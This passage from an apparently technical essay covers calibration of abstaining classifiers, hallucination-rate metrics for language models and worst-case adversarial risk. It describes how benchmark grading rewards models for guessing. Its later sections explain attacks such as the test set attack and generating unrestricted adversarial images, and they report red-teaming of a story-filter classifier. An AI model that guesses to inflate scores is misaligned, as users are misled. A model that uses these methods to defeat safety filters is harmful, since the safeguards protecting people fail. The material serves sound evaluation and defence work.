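2. Set the threshold at the score of the input halfway through the range still under search.
3. Count the answers and errors at that threshold, and compute the Clopper-Pearson limit with δ divided by the number of search steps, which is log₂ m rounded up.
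4. If the limit is below the target, continue among looser thresholds. Otherwise continue among stricter ones.
5. After the last step, return the final threshold and its limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using about 25,000 images for calibration and 25,000 for testing. They set δ at 0.001 and the target error rate at 2 percent, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. With the ResNet-50 network, the algorithm answered 59 percent of the test images and got 1.89 percent of those wrong. When only the first guess counted, coverage fell to 26 percent at the same target. On all the image collections they tried, the test error stayed below the limit the algorithm returned.

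The algorithm has two weaknesses. Its guarantee applies to the limit it returns, which can be above the target if the scores rank answers badly, so the designer has to check that limit. The published proof also assumes that each threshold was fixed in advance, but after the first step the search depends on the calibration labels. With 25,000 images, the 15 steps could lead to any of thousands of thresholds, but the correction covers only 15. Fixing the list of thresholds or the order of testing them in advance avoids this problem and is the better choice today.

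### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a newer family of methods that bounds the expected loss on the next input, averaged over possible calibration sets. The original version requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk doesn't meet that condition because it can rise, as it did for classifier X.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) handles this case. For a target α, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention α. The average loss is then at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. The method picks the loosest threshold whose average loss on the calibration data is at most α. This is the same obvious procedure that tends to select thresholds that do well on the calibration data by chance, but the paper adds a bound on how far its expected error can exceed the target.

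The overshoot depends on how much the chosen threshold would move if one example were removed from the data. Let K be the largest such move, counted in places in the confidence ranking, and n the number of calibration examples. The overshoot is at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where E[K] is the average of K over possible datasets. With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and an average K of 3, that is about 0.5 percentage points. In practice the designer estimates the overshoot by resampling the calibration data, and subtracts it from the target before choosing the threshold.

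Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90 percent accuracy on the images answered. The estimated overshoot was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90 percent without the correction and slightly above with it. Learn then Test, with δ = 0.1, led to more abstentions and more variable results across 100 resamplings.

The extra coverage comes with a weaker guarantee. The average selective risk can be within the target even when many individual calibration sets lead to a risk above it, and a designer usually has only one calibration set. Nobody has yet proved that the resampling estimate is reliable. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses a related loss, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data.

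*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives exact guarantees from finite data, but these too hold on average. It has separate methods for generalized and selective risk. Conformal control suits an operator who recalibrates often and cares about the long-run average. Learn then Test is the right method for a claim about one deployed threshold that must hold with a stated probability.

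### What zero errors shows

Suppose the strict threshold, fixed in advance, answers 800 fresh images without a single error. If the true selective risk is p and the answers are independent, the chance of a clean run of n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 800 answers the limit is 0.375 percent, or 3,750 errors in every million answers. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1 percent would pass the same test without an error about 45 percent of the time. For 99 percent confidence the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6.

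Solving the formula for sample size gives the values in the next table, one for each desired limit. The last column assumes that the classifier answers 80 percent of inputs.

| 95% upper limit | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error | Inputs to submit for no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375% | 800 | 1,270 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 3,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 37,500 |
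| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 | 4,740,000 | 3,750,000 |

The tester must fix the number of inputs before the test begins. A tester who finds an error at answer 2,900, starts again with a new sample and reports only the clean run no longer has a 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate. At ten seconds per label, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to check 3 million answers.

Answers must also be independent, and repeated attempts at one problem, or ten photographs of the same bird, often aren't. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) used a pool with an average of 4.74 answers per problem, in which errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 800 such answers are equivalent to about 300 independent ones, which would raise the limit from 0.375 percent to about 1 percent.

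In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) apply the 3/n reasoning to their own results. Their method stayed within its error budget in all 500 trials, which they note is consistent with a true violation rate of about 0.6 percent. However, the trials resampled the same data, so the 0.6 percent figure accounts for random variation from the resampling but not from drawing the original sample.

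### Estimating probabilities too small to count

For error rates below about one in a million, testers need methods that get more information from each run than whether the output was right or wrong. They also need a way to recognise failures without a person checking every input.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. They gave each input a score s, the network's output for the strongest wrong label minus its output for the correct one, so an error means s ≥ 0. With rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0,

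P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the level before).

The computer draws a batch of random inputs and sets the first level so that, for example, the worst tenth exceed it. It copies those inputs and moves the copies in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes a copy below the level. The worst tenth of the new batch then set the next level. Nine such rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 inputs per round and 100 steps for each, that takes about 9 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need a billion runs to find one error on average.

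Webb and colleagues sampled random pixel changes around labelled images, so the original labels still applied. Their results agreed with exact verification on small benchmark networks, and the method also ran on networks too large to verify. But if the random steps never reach an isolated region of errors, the estimate can be far too low. For an abstaining classifier, the score would also have to include the threshold.

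*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two other approaches to estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular word or word fragment as its next output, given random inputs from a specified distribution. Wu and Hilton first ran about 4 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, and selected outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

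The first approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then weights them to correct for the search. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as it would be from the original distribution gets one-thousandth of the weight. The second approach, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often such values would produce the rare output. Both outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. However, importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which may be impossible if only an obscure trigger produces it. Extrapolation doesn't need an example, but its estimate depends on the fitted distribution being right far from the data.

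In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the most extreme cases in a sample. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. They estimated this probability for a set of test queries and looked at how quickly the largest values grew as they added queries. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the largest values follow nearly a straight line, which they extended to predict the worst query in a much larger set. The forecasts worked for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, in sets with up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test.

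A classifier that always gives the same output for an image has no such probability, because it is either always right or always wrong on that image. A tester would have to extrapolate a continuous value instead, such as the confidence score of the wrong label. Extending the straight line also assumes that untested queries follow the same trend, which may not hold if a rare group of them fails for a different reason.

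### Every figure belongs to an input distribution

All these limits and estimates apply to inputs drawn in a stated way, and they can fail when only the mix of inputs changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for the overall error rate and found that, after a moderate shift in the mix of question types, the error rate exceeded its budget in up to 47 percent of trials. Separate thresholds for each group largely fixed this for two of their models on one benchmark, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

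Changing the task makes thresholds even less reliable. Balaji set thresholds on school mathematics problems and applied them to other reasoning tests. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new test was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 easier cases. The thresholds lost almost all their benefit, since accepted answers were typically wrong nearly as often as all answers to the new test.

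Selecting answers by score is closer to what an attacker does. Balaji had two models produce 32 answers to each problem and kept the one with the highest confidence score. In three of the four combinations of model and score with enough data to judge, the error among accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target. This happened because the selection favoured answers whose scores were too high, even though nobody was trying to cause errors and the problems came from the same source as the calibration data.

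An attacker can also submit inputs that the test distribution would never produce. Three million error-free answers on randomly drawn photographs bound the error rate at one in a million only for photographs drawn that way. An estimated error probability of 10⁻⁹ under random pixel changes to an image applies only to those changes.

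## Scoring language models that may decline to answer

Coverage, selective risk and generalized risk apply unchanged to a language model that may reply "I don't know", since that reply is an abstention. Testing is messier, though, because the answers are free text and a person or a second model has to judge each one. Testers also usually see only the reply, without a confidence score, so they can't sort the answers by confidence and draw a risk-coverage curve. Each test gives a single operating point, because the model's own behavior determines when it declines.

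A designer can add a confidence score computed outside the language model, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* does for scientific claims. A language model splits each claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, and a separate model rates how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any essential condition. The correct label for some claims is "not enough information", so a tester has to count that reply as an answer and only a withheld verdict as an abstention.

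### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models had no search engine or other tools and were instructed to answer only if confident, because no answer was better than a wrong one.

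A grading model puts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four classes, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

This metric is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It excludes correct answers, whereas selective risk divides the same errors by the number of questions answered.

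The current version has 3,000 questions. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At maximum effort, Artificial Analysis reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had led the original benchmark despite a rate of 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

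### Converting the rate into standard measures

Write A for accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and h for the hallucination rate. If there are no partial answers, then:

- generalized risk = h(1 − A)
- coverage = A + h(1 − A)
- selective risk = h(1 − A) / (A + h(1 − A))

Two models can have the same rate of 50 percent but very different selective risks. If the first answers 60 percent of the questions correctly and 20 percent incorrectly, its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 25 percent. If the second answers 30 percent correctly and 35 percent incorrectly, its coverage is 65 percent and its selective risk is about 54 percent. A user of the second model should expect more than half of its answers to be wrong.

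Artificial Analysis also publishes a Net Score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. With the score S written as a fraction, accuracy is (S + h) / (1 + h). The table's accuracies for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated with this formula. For Claude Fable 5.1, the published figures are the accuracy and the Net Score, and the rate h is calculated from them.

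| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Net Score | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 54 | 59% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 48 | 65% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 69% | 46 | 68% | 90% | 24% |

On 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

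Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate but wasn't among the top three Net Scores, so its score was at most about 46. Its accuracy was therefore at most about 49 percent, and it answered at most about half the questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a rate of 59 percent would mean a selective risk of 24 percent if its accuracy were 65 percent, and 37 percent if its accuracy were 50 percent.

Other tests use different measures, which convert in the same way. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark uses "attempted accuracy", which is 1 minus selective risk. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that, in the benchmark's recall test, GPT-5 declined 13.3 percent of the questions and got 64.3 percent of the rest right, while OpenAI's older o3 declined 1.9 percent and got 58.2 percent of the rest right. Their selective risks were therefore about 36 and 42 percent.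 The same results expressed as hallucination rates would be about 70 and 96 percent, which makes the gap look much wider.

A developer's own "hallucination rate" may measure something different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent and a few hours later gave 2 percent. Neither number can be compared with those from AA-Omniscience unless the questions and the denominator are the same.

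### What the rate leaves out

A low rate shows that a model usually declines when it doesn't know, but the answers it does give may still be unreliable. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 percent, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5 at high effort. Jackson and colleagues placed Haiku among the models with "higher reliability", but its accuracy was 16 percent, against 39 percent for GPT-5. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58 percent of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with about 56 percent of GPT-5's. Haiku made far fewer errors in total because it answered far fewer questions.

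An earlier list from Artificial Analysis ranked a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1 percent, which a model can reach by declining nearly everything. It is harder to get the top Net Score by declining, though Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined everything would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. Readers also confuse the two measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon had the best Net Score, and Argon had the lower rate.

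The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 6. Its hallucination rate is 24/30, or 80 percent. After further training, it correctly answers 5 of the questions it used to decline and makes no new errors. Its selective risk falls from 25.5 to 24.2 percent, but its hallucination rate rises to 24/25, or 96 percent, because the denominator includes only wrong answers and declined questions, and the model now declines 5 fewer.

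This also affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a weight of 10 percent for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent for 1 minus the hallucination rate. The model in the example would get 7.0 + 1.0 = 8.0 points from these two components before it learned the five answers and 7.5 + 0.2 = 7.7 points afterwards. Generalized risk would be a better second component because it stays at 24 percent.

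Partial answers cause a smaller problem. They count in the rate's denominator but not as errors, and they earn zero in the Net Score, as declining does. A model that is unsure of the last digit can therefore reply "25" instead of "24.8" at no risk. If 8 of 100 replies are partial, 60 correct, 20 wrong and 12 missing, the rate is still 50 percent, but coverage is 88 percent. Selective risk is 23 percent if partial answers count as correct and 32 percent if they count as errors.

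### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks for language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in the paper behind OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why models keep guessing. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is the better policy whenever p is above zero.

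Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40. The second guesses with a 10 percent chance of success, so on average it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. A developer who trains or selects models by the number of correct answers will end up with the second one. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave this incentive to guess as its reason for launching AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few special tests can fix the problem. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and they want the scoring of those benchmarks changed.

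Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of c = 1 − t.

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95 percent likely to be right averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, so it should answer. One that is 80 percent likely to be right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. Over a whole test, a model scores above zero only if more than 90 percent of its answers are right.

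With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, which gives the Net Score. Even this penalty reverses the order of OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA. Although o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, it scores −51, while gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

The choice of t greatly affects the scores. On the October answers, a penalty of 9 would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 18 points per 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 about −91, and Claude Fable 5.1 about −130. This comparison isn't quite fair to the two Claude models, which might have declined more often if they had been told the penalty, and that is a good reason to state one. The AA-Omniscience instructions say that abstaining is better than being wrong, but an answer raises the expected Net Score whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A model that followed the instructions by answering only when 90 percent sure would therefore score lower than one that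 answered whenever it was more than 50 percent sure.

### Objections to a confidence target

No single value of t suits a general-purpose model, which people may ask for both film titles and drug doses. Testers can run the same questions at several values, which requires more runs but shows whether the model responds to the target. UtilityBench instead gives each question its own error cost, but somebody has to judge every cost.

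High targets also magnify mistakes in the answer key. If 1 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows everything loses 1 point per 100 questions under right-or-wrong grading. At t = 0.9 it loses 10 points, because it misses 1 point and gets a 9-point penalty. Such mistakes occur in practice. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous or erroneous questions when it prepared version 1.1.

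The penalty is also wrong for some tasks. Artificial Analysis itself points out that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in programming, because a person can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work. This is a good reason to reward attempts in programming benchmarks, so the case for changing every major benchmark is weaker than the case for changing tests of factual knowledge.

A more serious difficulty is that a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to overestimate what they can solve, and that prompting alone didn't fix this. They trained small open models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right.

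One model, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, attempted 82.4 percent of the mathematics problems, almost exactly the 81.8 percent it could solve. But only 79.0 percent of its individual decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct decision, raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8 percent. Models trained only on the labels "solve" and "delegate" kept on average about a third of their original performance in mathematics, while those trained with reinforcement learning lost none of theirs.

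These results suggest that models can learn to decline the right questions, but that a scoring rule alone isn't enough. The objections about t and the answer key justify publishing more detail, but not going back to right-or-wrong grading. Given the raw counts, readers can apply their own penalty here too, but they would have to run the model again to see how it behaves under a different target.

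### An average over fixed questions

All these figures are averages over a fixed list of questions, so they depend on which questions are included. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, most models' Net Scores fell although the models had not changed. The rate is also calculated from fewer than 3,000 questions, because it excludes those the model answered correctly. For Claude Opus 5.5, about 1,040 questions remain, so sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

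Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since Net Scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. But nobody in these tests chose or reworded a question to make a particular model fail. Even Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4 percent means more than 50 wrong answers on the 3,000 questions, and an attacker who found one of those questions could ask it every time.

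## Defining worst-case risk when the attacker may choose any unambiguous input

When an attacker chooses the input, the natural measure of risk is the loss on the worst input the attacker may submit. To define this measure, a tester needs a set of permitted inputs and a correct label for each.

Let U be the set of unambiguous inputs, meaning those to which every member of a panel, following stated rules, gives the same label. Write o(x) for that label and f(x) for the classifier's output, which is either a label or "abstain". The worst-case risk of the classifier is then

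R(f) = max over x in U of 1[f(x) ≠ o(x) and f(x) ≠ abstain].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. A confident error therefore counts as 1, while a correct answer or an abstention counts as 0.

R(f) is the maximum of a set of zeros and ones, so it is 1 if the classifier makes at least one confident error anywhere in U and 0 if it makes none. The bird-or-bicycle classifier that got 4 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong at its strict threshold has a worst-case risk of 1, provided the panel agrees about at least one of those four. Its worst-case risk is also 1 at the lenient threshold and with no threshold, where it makes more errors.

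The definition doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, time or knowledge of the classifier, because an error exists whether or not anyone can find it. Brown and colleagues took the same view in their contest proposal, which required every defence to be open source. They wanted a model that makes no confident errors, and a secret model might have errors that are merely hard to find.

### The coverage condition

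A classifier that always abstains has a worst-case risk of 0, so the measure also needs a coverage condition. Brown and colleagues required correct answers on 80 percent of a private collection of clear bird and bicycle photographs. The strict threshold, with 796 correct answers in 1,000, would just miss that requirement.

This condition applies only to ordinary inputs. Abstaining on an attacker's input does not count as a failure, however clear the picture. If it did, the classifier would have to recognise every clear picture of a bird that anyone could make, which is much harder than never calling one a bicycle.

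The photographs also have to stay secret. Otherwise a designer could write a program that stores them with their labels, answers only when an input matches one, and abstains on everything else. That program would pass the coverage test with a worst-case risk of 0 but be useless on any new photograph. Even with a secret collection, the test measures only average coverage. A classifier could meet the 80 percent condition while abstaining on every bird in flight, if such birds made up less than a fifth of the collection.

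### How average error and robust error differ from worst-case risk

Generalized risk applies the same test for a confident error but averages it over ordinary inputs. Tests with a perturbation limit combine an average with a maximum. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write this combination as a "local adversarial risk". For a classifier that always answers, and with errors counted as 0 or 1, it is

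robust error = average over (x, y) of max over x′ within distance ε of x of 1[f(x′) ≠ y],

where x is an ordinary input, y is its label and ε is the perturbation limit. (An abstaining classifier needs a further rule, because abstaining on an altered image may be the right response.) The attacker gets the best permitted change to each starting image but can't choose the starting image.

Suppose a classifier that always answers gets 4 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong, and small changes can make it get another 296 wrong.

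| Measure | What the attacker chooses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Nothing | 0.4% |
| Robust error | A small change to an image drawn at random | 30% |
| Worst-case risk | Any unambiguous input | 100% |

An attacker who must start from a randomly drawn image fails 70 percent of the time, but one who may choose the starting image can pick one of the 300 and succeed every time. Gilmer and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe robustness under a perturbation limit as an expectation over the data rather than a worst-case guarantee.

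Uesato and colleagues use the local measure because the global one is hard to compute. A tester would have to search every input and know the correct label of each, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. If the permitted changes never alter the correct label, the local value is a lower bound on the worst-case value. Their own worst-case risk covers only inputs that the data distribution can produce. U is larger because it also includes composites and 3D renderings that a collection of photographs would never contain.

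Removing the starting image also changes what counts as an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers compared the classifier's output for an altered input x′ with its output for the original, the original's correct label, or the correct label of x′ itself. An unrestricted attacker may not have an original, so only the last comparison works. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that testers usually can't make this comparison, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. In the contest, the panel supplies those labels.

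Diochnos and colleagues define risk at a radius r as the chance that a random input lies within distance r of an error. At r = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. As r grows, more inputs lie within r of an error, and once r is large enough to reach every input, the risk is 1 if any error exists. Worst-case risk is therefore the risk when there is no limit on how far the attacker may perturb an input.

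The risk can rise quickly as the attacker changes more of the input. If a classifier gets 1 percent of uniformly random n-bit strings wrong, changing about 1.17√n bits per string is enough to raise the risk to 50 percent, and changing about 2.34√n bits is enough to raise it to 99 percent. For 10,000-bit strings, that is 117 and 234 bits. The proof of this result uses only the size of the set of errors, so it also covers an abstaining classifier that makes confident errors on 1 percent of strings. Photographs are far from random strings, so these figures don't carry over to them.

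Experiments on images show that a classifier can perform well within a perturbation limit and still make many errors beyond it. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, attacked five classifiers of handwritten digits. Each came with a proof that, for a stated share of the test images, no small change could cause an error. They trained an image generator to draw realistic images of a requested digit that the classifier would misread.

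People who labeled images that had fooled one of the five classifiers saw the requested digit in 80 percent of cases. For a classifier without a robustness proof, the figure was 90 percent. The proofs were sound, but the new digits lay outside the regions they covered. In a sample of ten, every image differed from its nearest training image by at least 0.84 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the typical limit on pixel changes is about 0.1. None of the classifiers could abstain, so a confidence threshold might have stopped some of these errors.

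### The five attacker action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit, which they call the action space.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people can't detect | No compelling real case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Uploading an altered intimate picture in which the victim is still recognisable |
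| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person | A television advertisement that sets off a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries some required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone with face recognition |

The unrestricted attacker in the 2018 contest proposal belongs in the content-constrained row. This attacker may build an image from nothing, and the image may look strange, but it must clearly show a bird or a bicycle. "Unrestricted" is easily confused with "unconstrained", but an unconstrained attacker could also submit coloured static, which has no label and lies outside U. Calling static a bird instead of abstaining therefore does not increase a classifier's worst-case risk.

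Whether static belongs to U, the set of unambiguous inputs, depends on the labels. If a phone's classifier uses the labels "owner" and "not the owner", a panel would agree that static is not the owner, so static belongs to U and unlocking the phone with it is a confident error. If a bird-or-bicycle classifier will receive irrelevant inputs in use, a tester could extend the definition to count any answer as an error when the input clearly shows neither class.

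Papers also use "unrestricted" for different sets of inputs. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) applies it to any image whose predicted class differs from human judgement. Dunn and colleagues explicitly include unrealistic images, as long as people can recognise the class. Later papers are often narrower. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of such attacks, describes a common usage in which the attacker starts from an existing image, keeps its label and produces an image that doesn't look modified. A classifier that withstands those attacks may still fail on a new photograph or an obvious composite, so comparing results requires knowing which inputs each paper allows.

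Attackers also differ in whether they want a particular wrong label or will accept any wrong label. With two classes, this difference disappears because each input has only one wrong label. How much the attacker knows about the classifier and how many queries they can make still affect how long an attack takes.

### The test set attack

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some errors on its test set. Many of the defences reduced the effect of small perturbations but raised the test error rate, which made this attack easier.

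Let q be the share of submitted inputs that lead to a confident error. This is the generalized risk, since an abstention also uses up a try. If the attacker draws inputs independently, then

- average number of tries to the first error = 1/q
- chance of at least one error in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At the strict threshold, q is 0.4 percent, so the attacker needs 250 tries on average. The chance of at least one success is about 4 percent after 10 tries (1 − 0.996¹⁰), 50 percent after 173, and 95 percent after 748.

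A limit on submissions gives little protection if the attacker has a copy of the classifier, as in the contest proposal. The attacker can privately test the classifier on a large collection of labelled images and submit only one that works. At 1,000 images a second, a million tries take about 17 minutes.

The attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The costume is a deliberate trick, but the granola bar and the cone are ordinary objects that people photographed.

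An attacker with no limit on changes can replace an input with one that the classifier already gets wrong, which *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls a "trivial" attack. For example, if the aim is to turn an 8 into another digit that the classifier still reads as an 8, the attacker can substitute any digit that it already misreads as an 8. This is a good reason to limit changes when studying how a network responds to them. In a security test, the attack still counts even though it is easy, and a defence has to survive it before results against cleverer attacks mean much.

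### Why counting images doesn't measure risk

Brown and colleagues support their case against the perturbation limit with a count of how few images it covers. They take images of 229 by 229 pixels, which makes 52,441 pixels, with 256 possible values for each. That gives 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ possible images. A limit of 16 steps in either direction leaves about 32 values per pixel, so each test image has at most about 32⁵²⁴⁴¹ neighbours. With 40,152 test images, the share of all images that lie near at least one of them is at most

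40,152 × 32⁵²⁴⁴¹ / 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ = 40,152 / 8⁵²⁴⁴¹ ≈ 10^−47,354.

The paper gives the share as 10^−4494, but its own formula gives about 10^−47,354, since the base-10 logarithm of 8⁵²⁴⁴¹ is about 47,359 and the 40,152 test images subtract only 4.6. The formula's inputs are also slightly rough. A range of 16 steps either way contains 33 values if it includes "no change", which makes the exponent about −46,650, and colour images have three values per pixel, which roughly triples the exponent. The share is vanishingly small in every case.

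A single confident error near one test image makes the worst-case risk 1, however small the neighbourhood, so the risk can be high even if these neighbourhoods contain only a small share of all images. Almost all of the 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ images would look like static to a person, so they lie outside U and the attacker can't use them. Nobody knows how many unambiguous images there are, or what share of them lie near a test image. The count of all images also doesn't show where the classifier makes errors.

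Gilmer and colleagues, who proposed the attacker taxonomy, disagreed about how much the volume of errors matters. Their main text suggests that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors cover more of the space open to the attacker. But Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues in a separate passage that the volume is irrelevant in most cases. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The method produces only one altered image for each starting image, so its outputs fill no volume, yet most undefended classifiers get them wrong.

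The volume of an error region determines how long an attacker takes to find it by trying inputs at random, but a directed search can go straight to a tiny region. This matters for measures that tolerate some errors. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count a starting image as a failure only if more than a share ρ of random changes cause an error. With ρ at 1 percent, an image passes even if 1 change in 200 fools the classifier. They argue that guarding against every rare change makes classifiers too conservative. Accepting rare errors to avoid this is reasonable for accidental noise, but an attacker's search may find the 0.5 percent of changes that cause them.

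### Graded measures of attacker effort

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all known machine learning systems made blatant, confident errors under attack. If every classifier has a worst-case risk of 1, the measure can't show which is harder to break. Researchers have therefore measured the attacker's effort instead.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how long people took to find an error by a classifier that filtered the output of a story-writing program. The classifier had to block any sentence in which a character suffered an injury. The researchers set a low threshold, blocking any sentence whose injury score exceeded about 0.2 percent. At that threshold, the filter also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, much as a strict abstaining classifier declines questions it could have answered. They trained successive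 versions on examples that had fooled earlier ones.

The versions performed almost identically on ordinary test data, missing 2 or 3 of 2,447 injurious passages, but the final version was harder to fool deliberately. Hired writers took 20 minutes on average to fool the original version and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, the times were 13 and 26 minutes. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes, but the time roughly doubled both with and without the tool.

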